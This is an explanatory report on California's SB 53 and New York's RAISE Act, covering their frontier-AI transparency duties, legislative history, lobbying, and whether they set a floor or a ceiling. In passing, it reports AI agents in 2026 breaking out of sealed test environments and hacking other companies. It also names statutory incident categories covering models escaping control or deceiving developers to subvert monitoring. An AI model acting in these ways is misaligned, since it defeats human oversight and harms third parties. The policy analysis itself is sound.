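# Do California's and New York's AI transparency laws set a floor or a ceiling for later regulation?

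## Background: how voluntary safety frameworks became law, and what "floor" and "ceiling" mean

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) are the first two American state laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI systems. They mainly require the largest developers to publish their own plans for managing that risk and to follow them. Neither law sets how safe a model has to be. Supporters regard the laws as a floor, a minimum on which legislators can build stricter rules, while critics fear they will be a ceiling, modest laws that companies accept to avoid harsher ones.

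Both laws apply to frontier models, which they define identically as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts their number at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

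The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

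### The voluntary frameworks

Both laws centre on a kind of document that companies were publishing before either law existed. It is usually called a "safety framework", though companies' titles for it vary, and the statutes use the term "frontier AI framework". METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a document, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by December 2025.

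The contents differ as well. METR found capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, in nine of the twelve documents. Eight set conditions for halting a model's development. All twelve included some protective measures for models in use.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows how a framework works. The company had defined a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In early August, OpenAI tested the unreleased model and concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the safeguards that followed: isolated test environments, restricted network access, automatic monitoring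 of the model when it acted as an agent, and a pause on internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to cross the threshold.

At nearly every step here, the company judged itself. It set the threshold, ran the test and chose the response, and it can also change the threshold. On 18 August, in the middle of the episode, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced upcoming changes to the framework. Anthropic revises its policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. While frameworks were voluntary, a company could also have dropped its framework altogether without breaking any American frontier AI law.

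### From a veto to three statutes

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which he describes as a liability law. Technology companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Newsom then convened a group of academics and industry experts, who published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener shaped SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Committee staff at the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

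Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred federal rules but expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on them. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Winshell (2025) was more critical in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, writing that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions.

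New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill of its own, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of chapter amendments. In New York, the governor negotiates these changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor after a bill has passed, and the legislature then enacts them in a follow-up law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amendments brought the RAISE Act into line with SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

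In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. Its act resembles the other two but adds a yearly audit by an independent body to check whether the developer complies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a significant step further. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

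| Bill | Governor's decision | In force |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Veto, September 2024 | Never |
| SB 53 (California) | Signature, 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signature, 19 December 2025; amendments, 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Signature, 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

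As of early December 2026, only California's law is in operation. The New York and Illinois laws so far show what legislators were willing to pass, but not how the laws work in practice.

### Floors, legal ceilings and political ceilings

Wiener calls SB 53 a transparency law. Such a law requires a company to disclose what it does and to act as it has disclosed, but does not specify how safe a model must be. A substantive mandate, such as a ban on releasing any model that poses unreasonable risk, sets the required result or conduct itself. The difference matters most for a developer with an undemanding framework, because following that framework may satisfy a transparency law but could not satisfy a substantive mandate.

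"Floor" and "ceiling" describe how a law affects later laws. A floor is a minimum that later lawmakers, or lawmakers elsewhere, may exceed. A legal ceiling is a maximum that the law itself imposes, usually through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law or state law displaces local law. If Congress passed a disclosure rule for AI developers and barred states from exceeding it, a stricter California rule would have no effect.

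Under a political ceiling, legislators remain legally free to pass something stricter, but the existing law has removed the will or the votes to do it. Opponents can argue that the state has already dealt with the matter. A governor can treat the existing text as the reasonable standard, and members who have spent a year on one AI bill may not want to take up another.

SB 53 sets both a floor and a legal ceiling. Its duties add to those under other laws, so complying with it excuses nobody from a stricter rule. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, has the same clause. But SB 53 also preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, home to several of these companies, cannot add such rules of its own. The California legislature can still amend the act with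 an ordinary bill. Only federal law could impose a legal ceiling on the states, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it.

A statute can limit later laws in practice even when lawmakers are legally free to go further, and New York in late 2025 may be an example. California's SB 53 had no legal force there, yet Hochul opened the talks over the RAISE Act by proposing to replace the stronger text legislators had passed with one that City & State New York (2025) described as nearly verbatim SB 53. Legislators won back some provisions, but the New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the result does not go substantively further than California's law.

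It is hard to say how much of this SB 53 caused. Technology companies were pressing Hochul anyway, and she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. Without California's text to draw on, she might have vetoed the bill outright, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so SB 53 may have made New York's law possible as well as lowering its requirements.

### The case for each side

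People who see these laws as a floor point first to a shortage of evidence for writing good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. A transparency law eases this dilemma because it obliges the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to produce evidence for better rules. It also creates what a stricter law would need, such as workable definitions and a state office that receives incident reports. A developer that breaks its own framework now faces a civil penalty, whereas previously it risked only embarrassment. The realistic alternative in California in 2025 was perhaps no law at all, since the governor had already vetoed the stronger bill. The Carnegie report calls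 SB 53 a critical first step and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the matter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the companies' reports.

Those who see a ceiling argue first that the companies gave up little. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, although they added that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, found a median score of about 18%, and judged many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. On this view, such a law still benefits the companies because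 it uses up a rare moment of political attention and gives them a moderate text to offer to other governors and to Congress. Uniformity also becomes a goal in itself, so a state that wants stricter rules must justify departing from the others. Hochul praised a "unified benchmark" between California and New York, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws together as a de facto national compliance standard. If Congress adopts the same text and preempts anything stricter, the political ceiling becomes a legal one.

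### What would count as evidence

If the laws are a floor, we should expect legislators to add to them. The clearest sign would be a later law that keeps SB 53's definitions and duties and adds a heavier duty. Such a law would be stronger evidence in California or New York than in a state with no frontier law, because opponents there can argue that the existing law is enough. It would also be evidence of a floor if lawmakers used incident reports or transparency reports from the first laws to write later ones.

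If the laws are a ceiling, stricter bills should fail partly because the existing laws are in place. Strong evidence would be a veto message citing SB 53 as sufficient, or a federal bill that adopted the disclosure model and barred states from going further. The failure of a stricter bill alone is much weaker evidence, since SB 1047 failed before any state had a frontier AI law.

Some facts fit both the floor and the ceiling accounts. A company may support a transparency law because it wants regulation or because it wants to avoid further rules. When another state copies SB 53, a second state can enforce the same duties, but the duties don't become stricter.

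Audits are harder to classify as evidence for a floor or a ceiling. Illinois now requires them, and Newsom has signed further bills on independent audits from the 2026 session, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Both steps go beyond the first laws, which suggests that those laws set a floor. But these auditors only check whether a developer complies with a transparency law. A critic can welcome audits as real progress in enforcement and still hold that there is a ceiling just below rules on how safe a model must be.

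## What SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require

Most of the duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require companies to disclose information. One important duty requires a company to follow the framework it has disclosed. The laws also set a few standards of their own, but none concerns how dangerous a model may be.

### Which companies and which risks

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers applies to the whole corporate group, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big corporation counts as large. Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine makes this point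 about the New York law, which has the same definition.

A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns little has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the attorneys general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so a start-up that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking these penalties.

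Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in both states and counts only harm from a single incident. It excludes harm that builds up over many separate incidents, however large the total. It also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, as well as lawful activity of the federal government and falls in a company's share price.

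### A year under SB 53

From 1 January 2026, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on its website describing how it approaches ten topics. The central ones are how the company defines and tests for the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what protective measures it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside testing, internal governance, incident response, the use of national and international standards, and how the company updates the framework. The remaining two topics are how the company protects the weights of its unreleased models (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere) and how it manages risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

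The company describes its own approach to all ten topics. The act does not list dangerous capabilities to test for or set minimum safeguards. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that neither state's law explicitly requires any particular test, so it is unclear how much testing a developer has to do. Once the framework is public, though, the company must implement and comply with it. The company must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

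When the stronger model is ready in spring, the company must publish a transparency report before or at release. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else they did to fulfil the framework. All of this can go into a system card, the document on testing and limitations that developers often publish with a new model. No official has to approve the report, and there is no waiting period between publication and release.

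Brookings observes that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. It expects the larger change to be cultural, as investors and customers come to treat such reports as normal.

The transparency report covers only models that a company makes available to others, so even its most capable model doesn't need one while it is used only internally. OpenAI's Astra, for example, was still unreleased when the company tested its cyber capabilities in August 2026. For such models, the company must send a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and reports to the office. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records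 law.

Now suppose that something goes wrong in the summer. The company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
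- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This list is narrower than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. In 2026, several AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If a hack like that caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer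 and the episode had shown materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether an incident meets either condition, and each company makes the first judgement about its own case.

The Office of Emergency Services must review the companies' reports and may send them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. It has no power under the act to order a company to change anything. It can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The RAISE Act has a similar provision, but New York would still receive copies of the reports.

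Staff may be the only people who know about a problem their company conceals, so SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not prevent these employees from reporting their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or punish them for doing so, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Other employees can rely only on California's general whistleblower law.

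Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who use it receive monthly updates on the company's investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the disclosures at least quarterly, except for those that accuse them personally. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

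The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. It applies beyond the documents the act requires, so a misleading blog post or interview could violate it. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that ran careful tests, announced that a model could not help with bioweapons and later turned out to be wrong would probably be safe. If it had never tested for this, the exemption probably would not apply even if the company sincerely believed what it said, because the statement would be unreasonable.

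Companies may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalty. A company can be penalized for a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above $500 million, and far less for the largest developers. The act does not define how to count violations, so the total penalty for a long-running breach is uncertain.

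The Attorney General must also learn of a violation before acting on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who view SB 53 much more favourably, also write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

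### What New York does differently

The amended RAISE Act repeats most of these duties, often word for word. It will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts universities' academic research, and it lacks California's exception for cases where the law strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

The most obvious difference is the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which will be 72 hours in New York and is 15 days in California. New York's clock starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. This makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal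 Preemption Debate* (2025), includes the 72-hour rule. A developer that operates the same model in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline. But the two states define a critical safety incident the same way, so New York will get earlier reports of the same narrow set of events.

New York also has a dedicated regulator, the office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), while California divides the work among the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General and the Department of Technology. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT will receive the reports, register developers and publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models. Spangler reported that its first full-time employee, announced in September 2026, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance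 at an AI security company. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, DIGIT has general authority to write rules implementing the act, and it may consider additional reporting requirements.

Large frontier developers will each pay a proportional share of the cost of this oversight. They must also file a disclosure statement with DIGIT that names their contacts, offices and major owners, and renew it at least every two years. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

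A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration statement and payment of its share. This is a little like a licence, but the RAISE Act doesn't let DIGIT refuse a company whose model is too dangerous, as a real licensing system would. The statement need not contain anything about safety. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it, or $365,000 over a full year.

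For more serious violations, New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one, on the same grounds as in California. EconoTimes reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit in November 2026 to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and that hiring was under way. The act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

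Some smaller wording changes in New York's law may strengthen the state's position. California lets a company choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, but in New York DIGIT must agree to the schedule. A framework in California "describes how" the developer approaches each topic, while one in New York "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. Gluck thinks the change from "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference. "In detail" could matter more, since it would help the Attorney General argue that a framework full of generalities does not comply.

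New York's law is weaker than SB 53 in that it has no whistleblower provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it also does not address whether cities may regulate AI. It therefore lacks SB 53's explicit legal ceiling on local rules.

### Sorting the duties

The table covers the duties of a large frontier developer. "Follow" means a company must do what its own framework says, and "state standard" means the legislature itself set the required conduct.

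| Duty | Class | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and any material changes to it | Disclose | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Disclose | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Disclose | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Disclose | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | Disclose | Yes | Yes |
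| Register owners and contact persons | Disclose | No | Yes |
| Implement and comply with the framework | Follow | Yes | Yes |
| Review the framework once a year | State standard | Yes | Yes |
| Keep unredacted documents for five years | State standard | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous channel | State standard | Yes | No |
| Pay a share of the regulator's costs | State standard | No | Yes |

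Some of these labels are debatable. The ban on false statements could count as a state standard, because the legislature set the requirement and a company cannot lower it in its framework. This report classes it as disclosure because it governs what companies say, not what they build or release.

A company's framework has to describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, so a framework with no thresholds or safeguards would arguably violate the law. To that extent the state has set a minimum, but only for which subjects a framework must address. A very high threshold or a very weak safeguard would still meet that minimum. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law, so the minimum could become more demanding in practice.

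The state standards in the table concern review, record-keeping, employees and fees. The whistleblower rules are substantial, and a company cannot weaken them by rewriting its framework. But neither law sets a maximum level of risk or requires a developer to withhold a model. If a company's tests showed that a new model could help amateurs build a biological weapon, the company could release it without violating either act, as long as it reported the results honestly and its own framework did not forbid the release. Both acts leave other laws in place, so the company might still face lawsuits under those.

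California's legislators knew that disclosure alone would not be enough. They wrote in SB 53's findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same sentence, but neither legislature made due care a duty.

### Disclosure and the speed of AI

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that lawmakers are right to begin with mandatory transparency, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If legislators had required specific tests in 2025, companies might now be running tests that no longer reveal much. A developer can revise its framework when its models gain a new ability, whereas a legislature may need a year or more to revise a statute. Even the 10^26 threshold, one of the few technical specifications in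 the laws, may not last, and SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to reconsider every year the definition that contains it.

The argument works well against detailed technical rules. It is less persuasive against a broad standard, such as a ban on releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk, because such a standard has no technical details to go out of date. The usual objection to a broad standard is that it is too vague for developers to tell in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. Hochul raised this kind of objection when she complained that New York's original bill lacked specificity. Legislators who want to regulate model safety directly therefore face an objection whether they write specific rules or general ones. A transparency law avoids both objections by leaving the specifics to the companies.

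Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, is much less favourable to SB 53. It rates the law on ten principles for governing AI, using a four-level scale. SB 53 gets its highest rating, "partial", on security, transparency and cooperation. It is rated "vague" on safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centredness, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. Safety scores low partly because the law does not ban the deployment of dangerous models, and accountability partly because it does not provide for independent audits. The analysis concludes that preventing catastrophic risk takes demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

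That phrase is somewhat unfair to the law, because developers must also disclose the results of their risk assessments, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty when they fail to follow their frameworks. Some of the low scores also reflect the choice of criteria. The data stewardship rating, for example, covers issues such as the origin of training data and intellectual property rights, which SB 53 was never meant to address.

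The scores for safety, accountability and governance are more informative because they concern the law's own purpose. Legislators elsewhere have since filled some of the gaps. The analysis faults SB 53 for lacking a dedicated regulator with binding authority, and New York now has an office that can write rules. Illinois has added independent audits, but neither state has banned the deployment of dangerous models.

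## What was removed before the laws passed

Legislators in both California and New York voted to ban the release of dangerous models before they settled for disclosure. California's ban was in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and New York's was in the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. The final laws include neither ban and omit most of the other duties that went beyond what the largest developers were already doing.

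### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the whole system down if the model proved dangerous. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. This duty of care was a substantive mandate because a court rather than the company would have judged whether the precautions were reasonable.

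SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire outside auditors to check their compliance, according to a staff analysis of SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the rules on which models the law covered.

If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold, and ten times as much for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

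Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024 on advice from industry. He dropped a state office for frontier models and replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it, and the Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

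In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

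SB 53 addresses few of these objections. It still selects models by computing power, whatever their use, and it adds a revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from most of the duties. Its maximum penalty per violation is a tenth or less of what SB 1047 would have allowed. The veto message is therefore a poor guide to which parts of SB 1047 would be dropped, because Newsom objected to the bill's scope and evidence more than to any particular duty, such as the audits.

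### The expert report and the July rewrite

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify".

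The experts proposed trusting developers to provide information about their models, since developers know the most about them. They cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, and argued that openness about companies' internal research would lead to better policy. They also recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report risky conduct that violates a company's own policy but breaks no law.

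The experts also wanted outsiders to examine the risks, to verify what companies disclosed. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) quotes their argument that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" to aligning companies' commercial incentives with the public interest.

Until 9 July, SB 53 was a modest bill with whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. That day, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the new requirements "codify voluntary agreements" by leading developers, which would make all of them compete under the same rules.

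The bill's sponsor, Wiener, therefore took the largest step towards existing practice before the late-summer negotiations over its details. He did not try to revive SB 1047's ban or its duty of care, but the July bill included some verification. The Assembly committee added independent audits, delayed until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, and approved the bill by 10 votes to 0.

### The late cuts to SB 53

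The bill lost its audit duty between that vote in July and the amended text of 5 September. The changes were so extensive that the committee had to hear the bill again on 11 September. Committee staff wrote that the amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main cuts they listed.

| Provision | July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
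| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Several kinds counted without actual harm | Most kinds count only if harm results |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
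| City and county rules on frontier models | Not preempted | Preempted |

Committee staff pointed out that the bill's whistleblower protections would no longer cover auditors or the outside specialists whom developers often hire to attack a model in search of flaws. These people are among the best placed to notice a problem.

The San Francisco Public Press (2026) argues that the new incident definitions turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". This is accurate for stolen model weights but slightly too strong overall, since dangerous deception by a model still counts as an incident even if no one is injured.

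Committee staff also noted that the audit duty had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. Without it, SB 53 still relies largely on trusting developers but has lost much of its means of checking them. A large developer that uses no outside evaluators only has to disclose that fact. A few amendments, however, added duties, such as requiring frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish basic facts about their models.

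It is difficult to establish who asked for which cut. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says he worked intensively with stakeholders "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. The San Francisco Public Press requested records of Wiener's contacts with industry, but he did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them. Lobbying records show that Anthropic, which supported the bill, spent $200,000 lobbying on it.

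The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still publicly opposed the September text unless Wiener amended it further. They did not get the changes they wanted: at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, no duty to justify redactions, and no special whistleblower rules for AI companies.

They also objected to the bill's focus on large companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. The working group had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason. But the amendments raised the revenue threshold fivefold, so at least one of the cuts went against the associations' stated position.

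The committee had approved the stronger bill unanimously in July and passed the weaker one by 12 votes to 1, so Wiener did not need the cuts to win its support. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

### How New York's bill changed

New York's legislators weakened the RAISE Act before Hochul became involved. The bill State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill in June. MultiState reports that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Assembly Member Alex Bores, the bill's other main sponsor, said labour law already covered most of what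 the whistleblower section did.

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) still barred large developers from deploying any frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing, so a developer could not have avoided the ban simply by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

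The bill also required appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of model weights or a critical failure of safety controls when there was demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had been hurt. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court to order a company to stop.

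In December, Hochul crossed out the entire bill and proposed California's text in its place, with a 15-day reporting deadline and a $1 million maximum penalty. Legislators saw this as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). They eventually won back the 72-hour deadline, a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations and a dedicated office. But the amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) has no ban on deployment and does not expressly allow the Attorney General to seek a court order. Its penalties are 90% lower than the June bill's.

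The switch to a revenue threshold also changed which companies the law covers. The June bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of their revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up thought to be training large models without any revenue. Under the amended act, such a company avoids the heaviest duties.

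In other respects, California's text was stricter than the one it replaced. It added requirements for a report with each new model and regular summaries of risk from internal use. It also lowered the threshold for the worst harms from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, before SB 53 became a transparency bill in July. New York's stricter provisions therefore can't be evidence that SB 53 encouraged other states to go further, though Transformer wrote in October 2025 that RAISE "builds on SB 53 in meaningful ways". SB 53 affected RAISE only later, when Hochul used it as the replacement text.

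### Lobbying over the RAISE Act

Several industry groups failed to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature. They then turned to Hochul, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two trade associations, asked her to veto the bill. By October, the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state, according to Transformer.

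The trade group Tech:NYC asked for something closer to Hochul's proposal. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that New York could align its rules with a framework "already more or less agreed to" in California, and that the two states would then have set a national standard.

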